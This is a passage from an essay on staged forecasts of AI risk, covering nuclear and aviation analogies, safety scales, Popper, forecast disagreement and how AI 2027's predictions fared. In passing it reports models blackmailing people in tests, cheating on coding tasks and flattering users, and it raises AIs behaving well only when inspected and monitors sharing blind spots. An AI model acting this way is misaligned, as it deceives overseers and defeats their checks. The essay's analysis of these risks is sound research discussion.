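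He also explained why the leading problem would change, an explanation missing from most lists of eras. Engineers had protected dangerous systems with so many layers of defence that no single failure could cause a disaster. But the layers made the systems harder for operators to understand, and the accidents that remained required several things to go wrong together. A bad management decision can cause such an accident by weakening several defences at once. Suppose a system has three defences, each of which fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million uses. If a management decision also disables all three once in 10,000 uses, accidents become about 100 times as common, and better equipment would hardly help because nearly all of them come from management.

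The same could happen to an AI company that protects a model with several monitors. If all the monitors rely on a single model that misses some kind of attack, adding another monitor that relies on it gives little extra protection. This is a reason to expect one problem to follow another, and it doesn't depend on a list of eras.

Reason wrote that his idea of hidden failures would be of little use if people could recognise them only after an accident. Specialists had to find general warning signs and show that these were connected with accidents across many systems. Hale told Waterson in an interview 27 years later that there was remarkably little good evidence that questionnaires about safety culture predict anything. He worried that companies were spending a lot of money on safety culture with too few proven results. So specialists can agree on the leading problem and still not know whether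 their main remedy works.

### Nuclear weapons

Scientists outlined several of the main dangers of nuclear weapons, including deliberate use, spread to other states, arms racing and accidental explosion, before anyone had built one. In March 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum of a few pages explaining how a uranium bomb might work. They warned that its use would probably kill large numbers of civilians. They also considered that Germany might build one, and advised Britain to start production quickly because the best reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb. Their design kept the uranium in separate parts until the moment of use, since an assembled bomb would explode almost at once.

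The problems also arrived close together in practice:

| Problem | Early evidence | When it became much larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate use | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | Not repeated, but hydrogen bombs in the 1950s greatly raised the possible death toll |
| Accident | Two fatal accidents with the same plutonium core at Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946 | Late 1950s and 1960s, when American bombers regularly flew with nuclear weapons on board |
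| Spread to more states | The Soviet Union obtained American bomb designs through spies in 1945 and tested a bomb in 1949 | Britain tested in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964 |
| Arms racing | Scientists in Chicago warned of a race in the Franck Report, June 1945 | The United States had about 300 weapons in 1950 and over 31,000 in 1967 |

Even the first use of the atomic bomb involved a precaution against an accident. William Parsons, the officer in charge of the Hiroshima weapon, had seen bombers crash on take-off, so he loaded its explosive charge only once the aircraft was in the air.

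Other problems arose only after technical, military or political changes. In November 1979 a training programme at the American air defence headquarters made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a large missile attack. Such a false alarm could hardly have mattered in 1946, when no country had nuclear missiles or computers to warn of them. As the United States stationed more nuclear weapons in Europe, the danger grew that allied troops or rogue officers would use them without permission, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons. Theft became a much more urgent concern in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and its successor states had trouble paying the guards of its nuclear weapons and material.

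These changes followed from decisions about where to put weapons and how quickly to fire them, and from the collapse of a government, so no one could have predicted them from a scale of explosive power. The equivalent for AI would be a problem that grew because a company gave its agents access to a power grid, or because a laboratory went bankrupt and lost track of its models.

The spread of nuclear weapons also shows how hard it is to judge a warning that people act on. In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared that if efforts to stop the spread failed, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 five states had openly built nuclear weapons, India had tested a device, and Israel probably had weapons too. The low number doesn't refute Kennedy's forecast, which assumed that those efforts would fail, but it doesn't confirm it either, since several countries may have held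 back for reasons unrelated to American policy.

Nuclear history has no close equivalent to misalignment. A bomb can explode by accident, but it doesn't pursue an aim or hide its faults from an inspector. The comparison is therefore most useful for understanding misuse, competition between states and the spread of models, and much less useful for predicting when people will lose control of AI.

### Scales borrowed from cars and laboratories

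Some staged accounts take their structure from safety scales in other fields. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace scales of automation, which are older than self-driving cars, to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. Liu and colleagues see the driving levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body, as proof that such a scale can support regulation and industry practice. Morris and colleagues drew on the SAE levels for their own scale of AGI.

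The SAE scale for driving automation has six levels, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive anywhere a person could. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At level 4, nobody has to take over, but the system works only in certain places or conditions. When SAE published the scale in 2014, it stated that the levels implied no particular order of market introduction.

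The levels of driving automation did not reach the public in numerical order. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, opened driverless level 4 taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and Honda launched the first approved level 3 car in Japan five months later. Google had abandoned the idea of handing control back to a driver after it filmed employees who stopped paying attention, some of them asleep. It skipped level 3 to avoid this danger, which was particular to the middle of the scale.

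Liu and colleagues classify AI agents inside organisations by level of autonomy. They score each agent on twelve aspects of risk, such as whether people can undo its actions, and combine the scores with its level of autonomy. One high score puts an agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so that a serious danger isn't overlooked because the average is low. The agent's owner reassesses it whenever its tools or abilities change, and doesn't need to forecast when that will happen.

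Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Biosafety level 1 covers work with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 covers work with viruses such as Ebola, which are often fatal and may have no treatment. It requires a sealed laboratory and either full-body suits or sealed cabinets. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American guidance allowed laboratories to test patients' samples at level 2 but required level 3 for growing the virus.

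A biosafety level classifies a laboratory and the work in it, without implying that the laboratory will later move to a higher level. A hospital laboratory can stay at level 2 for 50 years, and scientists can work with a microbe at a lower level if they learn that it is less dangerous than they thought.

Anthropic expects its best models to move up the scale because of the trend in capability. The scale itself adds a rule for what the company should do if that trend continues. Different models can be at different levels at the same time. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2 five months later.

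The two scales also rest on very different amounts of experience. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike analysed 3,921 laboratory infections, so a good deal was known about how microbes escape when the biosafety levels were written. When Anthropic introduced its scale in 2023, it left the upper levels largely undefined because no model had reached them. That was reasonable, but the resemblance to biosafety therefore gives no extra reason to believe that the safeguards at those levels will work.

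### Learning from accidents

Aviation became safe largely because investigators could study many accidents that the industry survived, most of which killed no one. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, of which eight were fatal. Investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, publish what they find, and have other airlines make the same repair. This process depends on speed, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes IATA's concern that slow investigations are holding back improvements.

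People can learn from some AI failures in the same way. This was possible after the attack on Hugging Face because people survived it and outside investigators could study what the agents had done. Fraud, biased decisions and many kinds of cyberattack also happen often enough for companies to learn from them. Aviation's methods of reporting and investigation seem well worth copying for these harms.

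The analogy breaks down if the worst failure leaves nobody able to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to align a dangerously capable system on the "first critical try" because a failure would kill everyone. Earlier, weaker systems provide practice, but he expects some of the important problems to appear only once systems are powerful enough to be dangerous. Unlike an airliner, a capable AI might also behave well during an inspection because it has worked out that inspectors are watching, as Byrnes and Kokotajlo warned. A long record of minor accidents could therefore make people too confident.

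Developers could still learn something from the clumsy deception that Byrnes expects from weaker models. It is unclear how much of it would apply to stronger models, and the aviation analogy doesn't help settle this because aviation investigators never dealt with a machine that had a reason to mislead them.

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because nobody can learn from a full-scale nuclear war and then try again. Governments had to work from accidents, false alarms and theory. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Engineers improved the weapons' safety devices over the following decades, so preventive work is possible without experience of the worst case. But the absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence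 of good management than it seems, because if the switch had failed and a war had followed, there might be no historians left to study it.

Time is the other difference. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, even though investigators knew the main cause and only one manufacturer and one type of aircraft were involved in the repair. The reader who answered Mukobi's forecast expected the whole moderately superhuman phase to last less than 20 months.

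## The objection that staged accounts are speculative

The later stages of AI development haven't happened yet, so critics often call staged accounts speculative. They may mean that the evidence is thin, that an account makes too many claims for all of them to be true, or that its writers stand to gain from it. More data could answer the first complaint, but it wouldn't remove a forecaster's financial interest, and a forecaster with nothing to gain can still make too many uncertain claims.

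### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument against forecasting history in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and later as a book. He used "historicism" to mean the view that social scientists can find laws of historical development and use them to predict the future. Marxism was one of his main targets.

Popper distinguished laws, which hold wherever their conditions do, from trends, which are facts about one period and last only as long as whatever sustains them. The growth of AI time horizons since 2019 is a trend in this sense, because it depends on companies buying more chips each year and researchers finding better algorithms. Popper did not object to people noticing trends, but he thought historicists went wrong by forgetting the conditions a trend depends on and assuming it would continue by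 itself.

In the book's preface he added an argument that he considered a refutation. Mises Wire and *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of the book, summarise the argument similarly. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, roughly because anyone who could describe a future discovery in detail would already have made it. So nobody can scientifically predict the course of history.

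The argument applies especially strongly to AI, because much of AI progress consists of new knowledge. A forecaster who says that researchers will solve alignment in 2031 is predicting a discovery that nobody has made. Forecasts about the years after AI automates research are even more vulnerable to the argument, because they depend on what AI systems would discover.

People can sometimes predict that a problem will be solved without knowing how. For decades, chip engineers forecast fairly well how many transistors they would fit on a chip, long before they had invented the methods. The trend they relied on could have ended at any time, but it gave them some basis for their forecasts. Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict what would happen under stated conditions.

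*Mises Wire* mentions a defence of this kind for Marx, that he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions, but sets it aside. Some AI forecasters have a stronger claim to this defence because they state their conditions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) announced that the AI Futures Project's forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

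Popper's objection to unconditional prophecy doesn't apply to conditional forecasts, but his argument that we can't predict future knowledge still does. The AI Futures Project assumes only that nobody chooses to slow down, so it still has to estimate what researchers will discover. Computing power is easier to forecast, because the supply of chips over the next two years depends largely on factories and orders that already exist, while better algorithms depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Cotra's condition raises a different difficulty, because a reader can accept her extrapolation without knowing how likely acceleration is to compound.

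An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead a policymaker. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people who ask what will happen if one party wins an election usually want to know what its victory would *cause*. Forecasters might expect fewer AI disasters if two governments sign a treaty, partly because governments willing to sign are already more careful. The treaty itself would then prevent fewer disasters than the forecast suggests. Anyone who bases a priority on a staged account needs to know what acting on it would cause.

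### How little evidence there is

Forecasters' data are mostly about AI systems much weaker than the ones they worry about. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers fitting a trend line to deaths caused by AI. There are too few deaths for a good fit, and the line would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But it would describe present technology, not the future technology that people worry about.

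The next transition is easier to study, but the evidence on it still conflicts. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based on confidential research, interviews and data from unreleased models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports that METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year.

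Soon afterwards, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the pace of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The gap may reflect a difference between the companies or between their measurements. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported.

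A simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows how much a forecast can depend on one poorly measured number. It predicts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Let u be the factor by which AI already speeds up those engineers, U the factor that corresponds to Automated Coder, and D the time in which u − 1 doubles. If the trend continues, the time remaining is

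D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 20 for U and five months for D. The date then depends heavily on u:

| Present speed-up, u | Where the figure comes from | Time from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |
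| 4 | Average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Both outside figures are probably biased. METR thought its study understated the speed-up, because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate it. The dates differ by more than two and a half years because they assume different speed-ups, which researchers could measure better today. In this case, the complaint about thin evidence is a reason to run more experiments rather than to stop forecasting.

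### Seven claims at 80% each

A four-stage account contains three claims about order, one for each transition, and four about dominant problems, one for each stage. If the claims are independent and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all seven are true is about 21%, the same as for Bowman's seven assumptions.

A forecaster could be fairly confident in each part of a staged account and still think the whole has about an 80% chance of being wrong.

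The first reply is that the claims are linked. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the forecaster understands AI development well, in which case each claim is 95% likely, and a one-in-three chance that each claim is only 50% likely. Any single claim is still 80% likely, but the chance that all seven are true rises from 21% to 47%. However, if "80%" means 80% likely given that the earlier claims are true, the forecaster has already taken the links into account, and the chance that all seven are true is still 21%.

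A better reply is that most plans don't depend on all seven claims. Amodei's request to the Senate depended on only two, that models would soon be able to help people build weapons and that misuse would then be the most important problem. If each claim has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 64%. Recommendations about later stages depend on more claims. If work on the stage after next depends on two transitions and one dominant problem, the chance that all three claims are true is 51%.

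Critics can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities. Someone who splits a claim they consider 80% likely into three smaller ones, and gives each 80%, lowers the estimate to 51% without learning anything about AI. The fair test is to count only the claims the recommendation depends on and ask how bad it would be if one failed.

Uncertainty about probabilities can matter even more when they are small. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the conditional probabilities being multiplied are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe requires two events, and the probability of each is independently either 1% or 50%, with even odds. The average risk is 6.5%, but the median is only 0.5%, because the average comes almost entirely from the one case in four where both probabilities are high. Bates emphasises that the risk is probably low. For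 someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, the average is usually the right number, but it depends most on the possibilities with the least evidence behind them.

The multiplication objection applies most strongly to detailed scenarios. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, concedes in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thinks working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. That defence is sensible as long as readers know they are reading a specific hypothesis that may be unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway AI self-improvement, had moved to 2028 before the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing the text would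 have been annoying. Other members expected later dates, and the writer suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

### How far forecasters disagree

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing about how the Cold War was going. According to Harford, Tetlock collected testable forecasts from many experts and reported in a 2005 book that they had been no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock later found some people who did much better, now called superforecasters.

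AI forecasters also disagree widely, though partly because they are dating different events:

| Who and when | Event | Stated condition | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Unclear | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Development as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) |
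| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the world's best human ones | The same | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, published June 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | That this happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

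The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last row from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Automated Coder milestone requires only programming, so it should come earlier.

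The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition readers often miss. On that assumption, the forecasts are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying them by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not moves to the late 2050s.

Definitions don't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which has to match the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than the institute's in ability, if not in price. Yet in November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report came out, so its panellists may have changed their forecasts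 since, but they would have to change them a lot to close the gap.

Forecasts of the same measurable event are closer but still differ. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

No single forecaster's range shows the full uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation here means variance, the usual statistical measure, the spread across the whole panel is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. Comparing forecasts also requires judgement. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, compared several people's AGI dates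 under one shared definition and admitted that applying it to some of them was a bit of a stretch.

Forecasts also change. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their own dates earlier by well over a year. In November the whole group concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's report. Even on the most aggressive settings, the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR's figures implied. People should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a plan that depends on a date has to work even if that date shifts by several years.

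In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

Staged accounts depend more on forecasters agreeing about the order of stages than about their dates, and the forecasts offer less support for an order than they appear to. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect Automated Coder before Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but that follows almost automatically from the definitions, since a system that matches the best people at nearly everything can also write code. The dates also don't show whether misuse becomes severe before people lose control of AI.

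### Can policymakers use estimates of existential risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, object in particular to forecasts that assign a probability to existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they accept that evidence about existential risk will inevitably be somewhat speculative, since concrete proof might come too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that some speculative risks, such as alien invasion, get little of their attention.

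They consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to look at past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction. The second is to calculate it from physical theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events that have never happened. They think that putting a number on such a judgement presents a guess as if it were a measurement.

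Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track whose forecasts of AI progress are accurate. She would use probabilities alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Accountability is a good argument for putting probabilities on events in the next few years, but a much weaker one for putting them on extinction, since someone could be excellent at forecasting benchmark scores and poor at judging whether a superintelligence would spare anyone.

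Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restrictive policies were likely to *increase* existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection succeeds against their claim, but as Englander acknowledged, it doesn't support restrictions either.

An unreliable estimate of a risk can be good enough to justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government values avoiding extinction at 100,000 times the measure's cost. The measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01%, so either estimate would justify it.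 If it cost 100 times as much, the threshold would be 1%, and only the experts' estimate would justify it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own rule is stricter, since they want policies that would do good on balance even if the risk were negligible. Much of what staged accounts recommend would pass. Protecting models from theft, for example, also stops ordinary crime. A long halt to AI development probably would not pass, so its supporters need some estimate of the danger.

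### Who gains from a forecast

Bowman's advice in *The Checklist* to stay close to the frontier gives his employer, Anthropic, a safety argument for doing something that also earns it money. He does say that the essay is his own opinion, and that it leans towards technical research because he leads a safety research group there.

Safety groups, too, have an interest in forecasting new problems, because those who name a problem are well placed to receive grants, staff and attention if funders and officials accept that it is coming. The field is also small. *Mother Jones* notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, and that both are among the field's most alarmed members.

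METR depends on AI companies for access, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff much the same access to its premises and researchers as employees have. Anthropic offered one co-author of METR's report a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR would now require someone in that position to withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. *Mother Jones* disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

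In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup and three colleagues argued that such expectations affect a technology by attracting investment, making a line of research seem legitimate, and helping people coordinate. Moore's law, for example, is the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years. Chip makers treated it as a shared timetable, and each firm invested to avoid falling behind, which helped make the forecast come true.

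A staged account could influence the events it predicts. If companies believe that automated research defines the next stage, they may hurry towards it. A warning can also prevent what it predicts by persuading governments to act. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king whose father caused his own death by trying to escape a prophecy.

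People can also become more confident in a claim as it spreads. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that people close to the production of knowledge are often less certain of it than committed users further away. METR called its estimate of AI's contribution to the acceleration very uncertain. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues gave their post the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They had other evidence and explained their reasoning at length, so the example fits MacKenzie's pattern loosely at most, but readers who see only the headline would benefit from checking METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 times.

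A motive still doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Someone who sells smoke alarms profits when customers worry about fire, but a house's risk of fire depends on its wiring. The motive does affect how strong the seller's word is as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a claim about AI is 50% likely, and a company then makes that claim. If the company would have made it 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the listener should stay at 50%. If the company would have made it 90% of the time when true and 60% when false, the listener should move to 60%. The company's interest doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before in either case.

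Companies with the same interests don't always publish similar findings, either. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit from seeming to be ahead, yet one invited a study that found a large acceleration and the other published a much smaller figure. Anthropic said it redacted details because they were commercially sensitive and because they might have shown rivals how to go faster, which would have increased the danger. Both reasons could be sincere, but since both support redaction, we can infer little from the decision about which mattered more.

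A more useful test is whether a recommendation goes against the interests of the person making it. Bowman wants Anthropic to prepare for a pause that could threaten its survival, and it is hard to see what the company would gain commercially from that advice. But Anthropic would want to stay at the frontier even without a safety reason, so the safety case for doing so needs support from people who don't share in the revenue.

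## Whether staged accounts can be shown wrong, and how they have fared

Readers have less reason to worry about a forecaster's motives when they can check the forecast against events. Critics often object that staged accounts cannot be checked this way because they fit whatever happens.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would conflict with it. Popper, whose argument against prophecy also bears on staged accounts, proposed falsifiability as the test of whether a theory is scientific. He thought that Marx's predictions about the coming revolution were falsifiable and had failed, and that Marx's followers had then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree again.

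People use "unfalsifiable" for three different faults. The first is that nobody could ever test the claim. For example, "AI will become dangerous once it is capable enough" fits every outcome if "capable enough" means capable enough to be dangerous.

Nobody can yet test other claims, such as whether an AI that outperforms everyone at AI research would escape its developers' control, because no such AI exists. A claim like this can still be true and important, so the lack of a test is no reason to reject it, though it is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who is nearly certain of it.

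The last fault is redefining a term to save a forecast. Suppose a forecaster says that AI agents won't attack anyone until they outperform human experts, and an agent attacks someone before they do. If the forecaster replies that "outperform" meant only "at hacking", the claim was testable when they made it but no longer is. Readers may not notice the change unless they compare the two versions.

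### The charge against predictions of doom

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they say their critics accuse them of destroying the world. The book's staged account is about as simple as possible. In the first stage, AI is too weak to resist correction. In the second, it could kill everyone if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first stage, but the ideas have to work in the second.

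Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems trained by anything like today's methods to end up with preferences very different from people's. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, rather than demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof. They say that a theory without such predictions is unfalsifiable in practice.

The book's online appendix does offer evidence from existing models, which have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do these things too, so the examples fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence because developers train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object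 that any friendly act would then fit the suspicion, and they compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

Their most serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would make them behave well, and afterwards claimed that their theories had always been compatible with both. This would be damaging if true, but the essay doesn't compare any earlier statement with a later one to prove it.

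Two of the complaints also conflict. If the good behaviour of today's models counts against the theory, then the theory does predict something about them, and the right criticism is that it seems to be false. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the theory is false on its natural reading, and that its defenders respond to criticism by switching to a reading that predicts nothing. That would be a good reply if they documented the switch.

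Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues raised other objections. One objected to its insistence that only empirical evidence could count. Another argued that fixing the faults of weak models gives developers practice, but that they would still face the one critical try. A third thought the question of alien drives was irrelevant, because a single person who became superintelligent might cause a disaster through ordinary selfishness alone. This last objection weakens the essay considerably, because a human-like urge to cheat that is a small problem in a chatbot could be a very large one in a system that nobody can stop.

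A more general reply is that whether evidence can test a theory depends on the rival theory. Many of the AI pessimists' predictions conflicted with those of people who thought AGI was impossible or expected it to be a passive tool. But an optimist who expects capable, independent agents that stay friendly would predict much the same events as a pessimist until AI is too powerful to correct, so neither forecast is more testable than the other before then. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by fixing each version's faults. Nothing that happens while people can still correct AI would prove that this will fail later.

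Their one claim about the near future is that the most plausible risks have precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (earning a good score by cheating).

### What one incident can show

The most useful evidence is therefore an event that one account expects and its rival doesn't. Suppose a staged account puts serious misalignment after AI reaches a certain level, and gives only a 10% chance that an AI agent will carry out an unauthorised attack before then. A rival account gives 60%. A reader who considers the two equally likely then learns of such an attack. The odds in favour of the rival become

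(odds before) × (chance on the rival account) / (chance on the staged account) = 1 × 0.6/0.1 = 6.

The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of the rival, or about 86% if one of the two accounts must be right. If AI had reached the level without any attack, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.9, and the odds would have been 2.25 to 1 in favour of the staged account.

Defenders of the staged account might say that AI had already reached the level when the attack happened. If attacks after that point are equally likely under both accounts, the incident no longer favors either one, and the odds return to even.

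Often nobody can be sure whether AI had reached the level. Let q be the probability that it had, and suppose that both accounts give a 90% chance of an attack after that point. The ratio becomes

[0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)] / [0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)].

This is 6 when q is zero, about 2.5 when q is 20%, and 1.5 when q is 50%. A one-in-five doubt about the boundary therefore removes much of the incident's value as evidence. A vague boundary protects an account in this way even if its author is honest. The defenders may be right about the level, but other people have good reason to believe them only if the forecaster set the boundary marker before the attack.

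### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, contains many predictions that others can check. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates more and more coding in 2026, then goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. As Lifland conceded on AXRP, this much detail makes the scenario less likely to come true, but it also makes errors much easier to find.

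AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first year with reality:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
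| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among top American companies |

Overall, the group estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. It averaged the predictions by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which it thinks is a less central sign of progress. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, and counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

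We can convert a pace into a date. If the scenario appeared at time t₀ and puts an event at time T, and reality moves at a share p of the scenario's pace, the event should happen at

t₀ + (T − t₀)/p.

AI 2027 was published 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the rapid progress it puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

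In August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. By the same formula, the rapid progress would begin between about March and October 2027. But the group had also stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly gone well. Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but not for judging a forecaster's accuracy, because misses would drop out of the record as they aged.

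The update lists several new misses. In AI 2027, China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. OpenBrain is also secure against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees in the scenario, but the group thought Anthropic and OpenAI were not. The largest numerical error was in public worry about AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, but still counted this as a miss.

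Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than forecast. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would have revenue of $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed that figure by the end of July.

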